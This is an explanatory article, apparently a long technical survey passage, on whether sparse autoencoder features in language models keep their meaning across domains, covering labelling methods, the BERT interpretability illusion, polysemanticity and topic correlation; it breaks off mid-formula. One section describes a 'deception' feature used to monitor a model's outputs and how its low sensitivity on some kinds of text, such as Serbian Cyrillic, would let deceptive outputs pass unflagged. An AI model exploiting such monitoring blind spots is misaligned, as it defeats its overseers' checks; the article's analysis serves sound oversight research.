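# Checking whether sparse autoencoder features stay consistent across domains and contexts

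## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for one to be consistent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It expresses each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction is called a feature. Many features appear to stand for something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, diseases or political leaders. Researchers therefore use features to inspect what a model represents, change its output and watch for unwanted behaviour. These uses rely on each feature's label, a short description that a language model usually writes after reading at most a few dozen passages. The label may fit those passages perfectly and still be wrong for text on other subjects, in other languages or of other kinds. Checking whether it is takes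 experiments, which need a definition of a consistent feature.

### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector, using information from earlier in the text. By the middle of the stack, the vector for "bank" in "the muddy river bank" differs from the vector for "bank" in "a loan from the bank". The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation vector.

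The network's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret one by one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those combinations.

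Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** is an activation vector with *n* entries, and **f**(**x**) holds *M* feature activations, with *M* much larger than *n*. Column *i* of the decoder matrix, **d**ᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*. The decoder sums *fᵢ*(**x**)**d**ᵢ over all features and adds a constant vector, and the result **x̂** should be close to **x**. A feature fires when its activation is above zero, and it adds nothing to the sum when its activation is zero.

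Training usually minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features (or large activations, depending on the choice of *S*), and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Without the sparsity term, the autoencoder could reconstruct **x** exactly by assigning one feature to the positive part and one to the negative part of every entry, but these features would be no easier to interpret than the original vector. Sparsity alone does not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure.

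Real autoencoders fall between these extremes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features don't capture everything the model computes.

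The function σ decides which features fire, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets all others to zero. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. Suppose four features have the values 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4 before σ is applied. Three fire under ReLU, two under JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5, and one under TopK with *k* = 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted JumpReLU partly because ReLU keeps weak positive values on tokens where the feature should be off. Under TopK, whether a feature fires depends on the values of the other features, so a value of 0.9 may be kept on one token and set to zero on another where more features have higher values.

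The training loss does not refer to concepts, labels or domains. If a feature fires on a concept in news reports but not in laboratory reports, the loss does not penalize the inconsistency as long as other features reconstruct the vector. Training therefore does not enforce consistency, though researchers hope to find it afterward.

### How a feature gets its label

The features of a newly trained autoencoder have numbers but no names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical way to name them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a 10-million-token sample of a web corpus, RedPajama-v2, through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the pattern. They put the cost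 at about $200 per million features, which makes the method appealing because no team of people could read through so many. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, offers similar automatic labels.

The choice of passages affects the label. Many pipelines show only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, called top-activating examples. Paulo and colleagues found that this often gives a concise, specific label that describes the strongest cases well but misses the rest of the distribution. Sampling evenly from strong and weak firings can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. The corpus also affects which features fire. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired on the RedPajama sample, compared with only 1% on the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data.

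Such a label is based only on passages where the feature fired. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) illustrates the problem with a feature whose examples are all harmful requests. The examples show that the feature fires on some harmful requests, but not whether it fires on all of them or on an arbitrary subset, because the person or model writing the label isn't given the requests it misses.

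Labelling a feature is still a prediction about how it will behave on texts nobody has looked at. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make this precise by treating an explanation as the name of a set of strings. The explanation then claims that a neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" implies that the neuron will activate on "2001" and not on "pizza", and either prediction could be wrong.

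Huang and colleagues also explained why a wrong label can get a perfect score. The scoring method they examined compared predicted and actual activations on ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron that fires only on "2000" is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The method can detect the error only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of detecting the error is about one in two hundred.

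When they tested 300 highly scored explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL on sentences written for the purpose, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and only half of the phrases they fired on fitted. These figures don't carry over to SAE features, because neurons are known to mix unrelated things. But the flaw in the scoring affects any unit that fires rarely, and SAE features fire very rarely. The label "years 2000 and 2001" was too broad for its neuron, and the same kind of error has turned up in practice. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well.

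More recent pipelines treat the label as a hypothesis from the start. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed to distinguish between them. They report that this produces better explanations than a single reading of examples. This is closer to what Bricken and colleagues asked for in 2023, which was that a feature's description make sense on diverse data, including artificial or off-distribution examples meant to test it.

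### Sensitivity and specificity, domain by domain

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That definition contains two demands. The feature must fire when the concept is there, and it must stay silent when the concept is missing. For texts from one domain *D*, two fractions measure them:

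$$\text{sensitivity}_D = \frac{\text{texts in } D \text{ with the concept on which the feature fires}}{\text{all texts in } D \text{ with the concept}}$$

$$\text{specificity}_D = \frac{\text{texts in } D \text{ without the concept on which the feature stays silent}}{\text{all texts in } D \text{ without the concept}}$$

A domain is a body of text that shares a subject, source, format or language, such as legal documents or forum questions. A feature is consistent across domains if its sensitivity and specificity are both high in every domain tested. Both are necessary because a feature that never fires has 100% specificity, and one that fires on everything has 100% sensitivity. Whoever wants to use the feature decides how high they need to be.

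Researchers use these words differently. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which statisticians call precision. Tian and colleagues measure "feature sensitivity" on new texts that resemble the feature's own activating examples, without using a label. A feature can therefore score well on that measure but still miss cases covered by a label broader than those examples.

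Features fire on tokens, so researchers must also decide what counts as firing on a text. Huang and colleagues took the highest activation over all the tokens of a phrase. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) looked only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fires only in mid-sentence would count as firing under the first rule but not the second.

To see why the two fractions need to be calculated separately for each domain, suppose a feature is labeled "expressions of uncertainty" and someone tests it on 2,000 texts, half of which contain the concept.

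| Domain | Texts with the concept | Feature fires | Sensitivity | Texts without it | Feature silent | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 800 | 760 | 95% | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Code comments | 150 | 138 | 92% | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Medical notes | 50 | 10 | 20% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| All pooled | 1,000 | 908 | 91% | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

The pooled row looks excellent because news supplies 80% of the texts, so the near-total failure on medical notes lowers the pooled sensitivity by only a few points. A plain average of the three domains would be 69%, which would suggest a problem but not show which domain is responsible. The small sample doesn't explain the failure, because ten successes in fifty give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33% for the true rate. Perhaps doctors write "?PE" or "r/o pneumonia" where a journalist writes "it remains unclear whether",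 and the feature fires only on the journalist's phrasing. The table can't confirm this, because medical notes also differ from news in other ways.

### New subject, new form, new surroundings

The term "generalisation" tends to cover three kinds of novelty. One is a text that applies the concept to a new subject. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a concept chosen for the purpose, answerability, which is whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. In a reading exercise, an unanswerable question asks for a fact that the passage leaves out. In a set of equations, it asks for *n* × *t* when the text gives values only for *n* and *u*. In another set, it asks for the age of a person who is not famous. These questions share hardly any words, but a feature for answerability should treat them alike. Features that did well on one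 of the sets had uneven results on the others.

A text may instead keep its subject and change its form, meaning its language, script, format or wording. Serbian makes it unusually easy to change only the script, because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne compared the same Serbian sentence in both alphabets, where only the script differs; Serbian with Russian, both in Cyrillic, where the language differs; and an English sentence with its paraphrase, where only the wording differs.

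A familiar word may also appear in a new context, meaning the text around it. A token's activation vector depends on its context, so the same word can activate a feature in one sentence and not in another. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The features they had identified as Spanish were more active on those nouns than when the nouns stood alone, and the French and Korean features were less active.

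When a Spanish feature fires on a French word in a Spanish text, whether that is an error depends on the feature's label. It is an error if the label is "Spanish words", but correct if the label is "text in Spanish". A feature should keep firing when its concept appears in a new subject or form. When the same word appears in new surroundings, the concept may be absent, and then the feature should not fire. For example, a feature for stopping that fired on every "stop" would respond consistently to the word but would be wrong about "don't stop".

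Most comparisons between domains change several things at once. Medical notes, for example, differ from news in subject matter, abbreviations and clipped format, and they use familiar words in unfamiliar contexts. A drop in a feature's sensitivity between news and medical notes shows that the feature is inconsistent, but to learn why, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

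### Comparing whole sets of features

Given such a pair, a researcher can follow one feature or compare all the features that fire. The usual measure for the whole set is Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. Writing *F*(*s*) for the set of features that fire on text *s*,

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

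In an autoencoder with five features, an English sentence about a summit meeting might activate features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its translation might activate 2, 3 and 5. Two features would be active on both sentences and five on at least one, so the overlap would be 2/5, or 0.4. The overlap would be 1 if the two sets were identical and 0 if they shared no features.

Whether an overlap of 0.4 is high depends on how much unrelated texts overlap. Karne found an average overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 when the Russian sentence was about something else. The difference between those numbers is the evidence for shared meaning, and 0.39 would be hard to interpret alone. Jaccard overlap also summarizes a whole set of features, so it doesn't show which individual features are inconsistent. If feature 1 in the example is the one labeled "political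 leaders", it has failed on the translation, but the overlap of 0.4 doesn't show that. Karne found substantial overlap between sets and, in the same experiment, individual features that missed Serbian versions of a sentence up to four times as often as English paraphrases.

Jaccard overlap in this sense compares two texts under one autoencoder. Other researchers use "consistency" to describe whether two autoencoders, trained on the same model from different random starting points, learn the same features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as matched if some direction in the other run has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own, where 1 would mean that the two directions are identical. This calculation uses no text, so a feature could reappear in every training run and still fail to fire on relevant medical notes each time. A feature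 found in only one run could also fire correctly in every domain. Even when a feature recurs in two different language models, both copies may fail in the same domain. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses another sense, "feature-effect consistency", which is how similarly changing a feature affects the model's output in different contexts.

### Relying on a feature labelled "deception"

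Bricken and colleagues proposed using sparse autoencoders to monitor a network for the activation of a particular feature, among other uses, and Templeton and colleagues later found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose a company runs such a feature, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, over 100,000 of its model's outputs, of which 100 are deceptive. The feature catches 90 of the 100 but also fires on 999 of the 99,900 honest outputs, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. The false alarms are a nuisance, but people can spot them by reading the flagged outputs, see what sets the feature off, and adjust.

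Low sensitivity in one domain produces no such feedback. If the feature is as insensitive on some kind of text as the invented one was on medical notes, it misses four in five deceptive outputs there, and the record looks the same as it would if the model had been honest. Karne raises this case with a "deception" feature that fires in English, less reliably in Russian, and less still in Serbian Cyrillic, though its label does not indicate any difference. An average over all traffic would not help much, as the pooled row of the table shows. The auditor needs sensitivity figures for each kind of text the model produces, including the rare kinds.

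Specificity raises a harder problem here, because someone has to decide what "without the concept" means. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on a summary of a novel about a con artist is correct if its label means "text about deception", but wrong if an auditor takes it to mean that the model is deceiving somebody. The test set should therefore include both honest texts about deceit and deceptive texts in every domain.

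## Why can a single dataset give the wrong meaning for a feature?

A feature's top-activating examples in one corpus may share something that its top-activating examples in another corpus lack. Researchers found this problem in neurons before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that many individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, seemed to have a clear meaning in one corpus and an equally clear but unrelated meaning in another. The advice to test an interpretation on several datasets goes back to this study.

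### One neuron, three meanings

Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who looked only at these questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles", or perhaps "questions about what a song means". The top sentences from Wikipedia all began with a date and then described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

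The model was the same each time, and only the sentences changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT to find out how common this was. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and they used the marker's final vector, which has 768 entries, to represent the whole sentence. Each entry is a neuron, and its top-activating sentences are the ten with the highest values for that entry. They also picked random directions, which mix all 768 entries, and took the ten sentences furthest along each one. As a baseline, they drew sets of ten sentences at random.

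Two annotators then read each set and looked for a shared property, such as a similar length or a recurring phrase. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random. The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Corpus | Sentences | Top ten for a neuron | Top ten for a random direction | Ten random sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
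| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The samples are small, and the effect looks weaker in novels, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too wide to be sampling error. The patterns also changed with the corpus, with each neuron averaging about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

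In the random directions column, the top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's, though there is no particular reason for an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers to stand for a concept. This is the most damaging result in the table because it shows that a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a direction has any meaning.

### Where the patterns come from

A map gives a rough analogy. The northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while those in Chile lie in or near a desert. Each group shows a strong pattern, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "desert". The patterns arise because the two countries occupy different parts of the map and neighbouring towns tend to be alike.

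Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT. The corpora occupy different regions of the space, since a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. Similar sentences also lie close together. To test whether this closeness produced the patterns, they compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten are just a cluster of neighbours, the two distributions should overlap. They overlapped more for sets with a pattern than for sets without one (average scores of 0.026 and 0.010, *p* = 0.0004), but the difference was not significant in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

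The annotators may have imagined some patterns. Two of the six annotators found a pattern in fewer than 60% of the directions they read, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions. Imagined patterns can't explain the main result, because the same people seldom agreed on a pattern in random sets.

Outlier sentences may also have contributed to the illusion, but it persisted when the researchers left out the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and even the furthest 10%. In the Quora corpus, that 1% filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. That question has quotation marks inside quotation marks, like the song questions that activated neuron 221, so such outliers may have contributed to the "song titles" reading.

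### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept. On the map, the midday sun stands further to the south the further north one goes, in Italy and Chile alike.
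- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies. Going north brings colder weather in Italy but warmer weather in Chile.
- A **local concept** forms a cluster and has no direction. German-speaking towns sit together in one corner of Italy, and no compass bearing leads to more and more of them across the map.

A feature that is consistent across domains would have to track a global concept. To look for such concepts in BERT, the researchers used single tokens as stand-ins. For each neuron and corpus, they sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and counted how often a token appeared in each group. A neuron-token pair was monotonic in that corpus if the counts rose at every step or fell at every step, for example 50, 44, 39, 31 and 20. They tested 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus, which gives about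 703,000 pairs with BERT's 768 neurons.

Between 23% and 30% of pairs were monotonic in any one corpus, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four. The chance rate for one corpus is 1.7%, since five different counts can fall in 5! = 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. It would be easy to conclude that 1.9% is barely above chance. But 1.7% is the chance of passing the test once, and these pairs passed it four times. If the order of the counts were random and independent in each corpus, the probability would be

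$$\left(\frac{2}{5!}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{60^4} = \frac{1}{12{,}960{,}000}$$

At that rate, one would expect 0.05 monotonic pairs among the 703,000, but the study found about 13,000. Most of them also changed in the same direction in all four corpora, with 0.8% of all pairs rising in every corpus and 0.8% falling. Some directions in BERT therefore keep a relation to the same tokens across very different texts.

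Still, most relations didn't hold across corpora. Of the pairs that were monotonic in a given corpus, only 6% to 8% were monotonic in all four. If the corpora were independent, each with its measured rate, 0.5% of all pairs would be monotonic in all four. The actual share of all pairs was about four times that. About a fifth of the pairs that were monotonic in both the novels and the question-answering passages rose in one corpus and fell in the other.

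The test provides only limited evidence about concepts. It ignores the size of the change, so a slight but steady drift can pass in a corpus of 200,000 sentences. Measuring the strength of an association requires a correlation statistic. The tokens that passed most often were a quotation mark and common words such as "can" and "is", which suggests that BERT's global directions have more to do with grammar and punctuation than with subjects like music or war.

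### What changes with sparse autoencoders

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. If this explanation is right, sparse autoencoders should largely fix the problem, since they are designed to separate concepts that share neurons. The original explanation is based on where the corpora lie in embedding space and how sentences cluster there, and it applies to random directions as much as to neurons. On that explanation, better directions would not help much if people still interpreted them from ten examples in one region.

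SAE features do have two advantages over BERT's neurons. First, they are usually inactive. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so it always has ten top-scoring sentences, even in a corpus that has nothing to do with whatever the neuron tracks. A sparse feature may not fire in that corpus at all, and finding no examples is better than finding ten misleading ones. Second, researchers read features token by token. A vector for a whole sentence reflects its subject, wording and length, and any of these can produce a pattern. If a feature fires on one word in a passage, many of those patterns disappear. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis on individual tokens.

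Neither advantage helps when a feature fires on two things and the corpus contains only one of them. A broader corpus seems likely to help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote a particular next word, reports that the top examples for its neurons came from at least two of the datasets that make up the Pile. This is some reassurance, but the paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron peaked only in one kind of text.

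The BERT data suggest this is a serious worry. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other. Merging the corpora first would have produced a top ten from only one corpus in those cases, hiding the second meaning. So a mixed corpus helps only if researchers examine the examples from each part separately.

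A more radical remedy is to compute the input that activates a unit most, without using a corpus. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this for 924 BERT neurons. The computed inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. They conclude that words can't capture what a neuron encodes. However, the computed inputs were vectors that resembled no word in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT would never receive them from text. A sample of medical notes is therefore more useful for learning how a unit behaves on medical notes.

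SAE features may still be partly polysemantic. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of several concepts. On a part-of-speech dataset, concepts shared about 38% of these units in the original model and about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features. That is a large improvement, but a good deal of overlap remains. Some of it may be legitimate, since two parts of speech can share a property that should have its own feature.

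### Baked cookies and browser cookies

Words with several senses offer a more concrete test because the right answer is known. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging autoencoders by whether their features distinguish such senses, since the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity don't capture this.

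*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B that fired on "cookies" both in recipes and in text about web browsers and data tracking. It would look like a baking feature on a corpus of recipes and an online tracking feature on a corpus of privacy policies. This is a milder case than neuron 221, because the two meanings share a word and the label "the word *cookies*" would be accurate. But a researcher who used the feature to detect discussions of privacy would also flag recipes.

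Levinson's remedy is to change the training. A second, much smaller autoencoder learns to rebuild the decoder directions of the main one from a limited set of shared parts. If it can rebuild a direction easily, that direction is probably a blend of things that other features also use. With **d**ᵢ for the direction of feature *i* and **d̂**ᵢ for its reconstruction, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

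The penalty for each feature is close to 1 when the small autoencoder reconstructs its direction well and close to 0 when it reconstructs it poorly. σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The main autoencoder's loss includes the average penalty over all features, which pushes each direction away from what the small autoencoder can reconstruct. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder and five for the small one.

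After this training, one feature covered cookies as food and two others covered cookies as web technology. Levinson reports three similar splits, listed below with their "fuzzing" scores. These scores measure how well a language model, given a feature's label and two passages, can pick the real passage over one whose most strongly activating tokens were replaced at random. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

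| Word | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cookies | one feature (0.493) | baking (0.548); web privacy (0.345 and 0.541) |
| flash | one feature (0.602) | sudden event (0.363); Adobe Flash (0.725) |
| too | one feature (0.727) | "excessively" (0.681); "also" (0.174) |
| let | one feature (0.641) | suggestion (0.646); change of topic (0.273); permission (0.497) |

Six of the ten new features scored lower than the blended feature they replaced. The blended feature for "too" fired on both "too hot" and "me too". Its label mentioned only the sense of excess, but the feature still got the highest score in the table. A label can leave out half of what a feature does and still pass this kind of test, much as the neuron labels that Huang and colleagues examined could pass theirs.

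The average gains were modest. In GPT-2 large, the mean fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of matched features improved. A measure of how often features fire together fell by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The results for Gemma are more tentative because its autoencoders had not finished training. The four words also don't show how often the penalty separates meanings, because Levinson picked them from a list of candidate splits and any two training runs produce somewhat different features.

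*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves, for data built from known concepts, that limiting polysemanticity more strictly requires either more active features or worse reconstruction. In its toy model, the best amount of blending depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. If this carries over to real models, the training corpus influences which meanings share a feature, and the corpus used for labelling influences which of those meanings people notice.

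### Measuring hidden polysemanticity

Blending can be measured when the concepts are known in advance. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this with the letters of the alphabet, choosing one feature to represent each letter. In an autoencoder with 640 active features per token, a letter's feature fired on at least half the tokens for each of 8.9 different letters on average. Sparse features are normally protected from misreading because they are inactive on most tokens, but that protection is largely lost when so many features are active.

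For most features nobody has such a list of concepts, and researchers have to judge a feature by how well its label predicts its behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the usual way of doing this hides polysemanticity in the features that matter most. An average over all features treats them equally, although a few account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang therefore compute each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on a token:

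$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

They average this over many tokens, sort the features into four groups from most to least dominant, and test 20 from each. A language model writes a short label for each feature based on its 20 strongest passages. Using only that label, the model then ranks three other passages, which have high, medium and low activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

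Ranking passages by how strongly a feature fires is a harder test of its label than predicting whether the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires strongly on Socrates and more weakly on Los Angeles, but its label mentions only Socrates. If a passage about Los Angeles is the medium example, someone using the label has no reason to rank it above a passage where the feature doesn't fire.

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. Zhang and Wang picked two autoencoders for their large gaps (11.8 and 9.5 percentage points), but a standard yes-or-no test on the same features showed practically no difference. The evidence from larger models is mixed. The most dominant features did worse in 75% of the autoencoders tested for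 Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is no more than expected if dominance made no difference.

A low score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings. Some dominant features with very low scores had labels about XML tags and their attributes. These features may also fire on things missing from the strongest passages, or they may fire only on XML and the language model couldn't tell which tags activate them more. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their score is a proxy. In artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and didn't need a language model to judge, dominant features were again somewhat less likely to stay within one concept.

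They also describe the opposite problem, in which several features split one concept by context. One feature might respond to colour words in one grammatical role and another to colour words elsewhere, while both add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction. If a corpus contains only one of those contexts, the label "colour" will fit the feature that responds there perfectly, but it will be too broad because that feature doesn't respond to colour words in the other context.

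A label can score high and still miss a second meaning that the feature has only in other kinds of text. The passages used for the ranking are new to the language model, but they come from the same corpus as the passages used to produce the label. For example, a unit that behaved like neuron 221 could score very well with the label "song titles" if it were tested only on Quora questions.

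## How is a feature's correlation with a topic established?

To find out whether a feature correlates with a topic, a researcher needs texts on which it fired weakly or not at all, as well as its strongest examples. The usual procedure is to collect documents with known topics, reduce the feature's activity on each document to one number, measure how closely that number tracks the topic, and compare the result with what would be expected by chance.

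In 2023, researchers at Anthropic ran an early version of this test, token by token, on a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. For each piece of text *s*, they estimated the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when *s* is more probable in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the score. The feature missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", on which another feature fired instead. For a feature that responded to DNA sequences, the labels were also at fault, because the score overlooked sequences broken up by spaces or punctuation and the feature did not.

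A script such as Arabic is a fixed set of characters, so a formula can identify text written in it. The researchers chose their features partly for this reason, and noted that text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to define this way. Most topics are also hard to define with a formula, so text about them has to be labelled another way.

### Topic labels

The easiest way to label a passage's topic is by the dataset it came from. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) takes its general text from Wikipedia, its legal and financial text from two other datasets, and its medical text from PubMedQA, a collection of questions and answers about biomedical research. A feature that separates the medical passages from the general ones may respond to medicine, but it may also respond to the prose of research papers or to the way people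 write answers.

Datasets that sort similar documents by subject carry less risk of confusing format with topic. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. The questions share a format, so a feature that distinguishes their subjects is probably not responding to the format. But exam questions are a single kind of text, and a correlation found in them may not hold in other kinds.

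### From token activations to one number

A document may have thousands of tokens, and the feature has an activation *f*(**x**ₜ) on each of them. There are four common ways to pool these activations into a single number for a document of *T* tokens:

$$A_{\max} = \max_t f(\mathbf{x}_t) \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} f(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$A_{\text{last}} = f(\mathbf{x}_T) \qquad A_{\text{count}} = \#\{t : f(\mathbf{x}_t) > q\}$$

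If a feature's activations on a six-token text are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and 0, the maximum is 8, the mean is 1.7, the last value is 0, and the count above a threshold of 5 is 1.

The maximum catches a single mention in a long document, but it also rises with length. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a thousand, at random. It will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and in 86% of 2,000-token texts. If the legal documents in a sample are long and the medical ones are short, it will look like a legal feature. The mean corrects for length, but a feature that fires strongly on one decisive sentence barely raises the average.

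The model has processed the whole text by the last token, so testing features only there saves compute, but this test detects some features more readily than others. Luo and colleagues built an autoencoder whose features carry their earlier activations forward, each at its own learned rate. Features whose activations faded quickly fired more often than expected on nouns, and those whose activations lasted longer did so on punctuation and conjunctions. Since many texts end with a full stop, testing only the last token would miss many features that respond to nouns.

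Their experiments also show how much pooling can matter. They took a standard autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and replaced each activation with a running average:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) f(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

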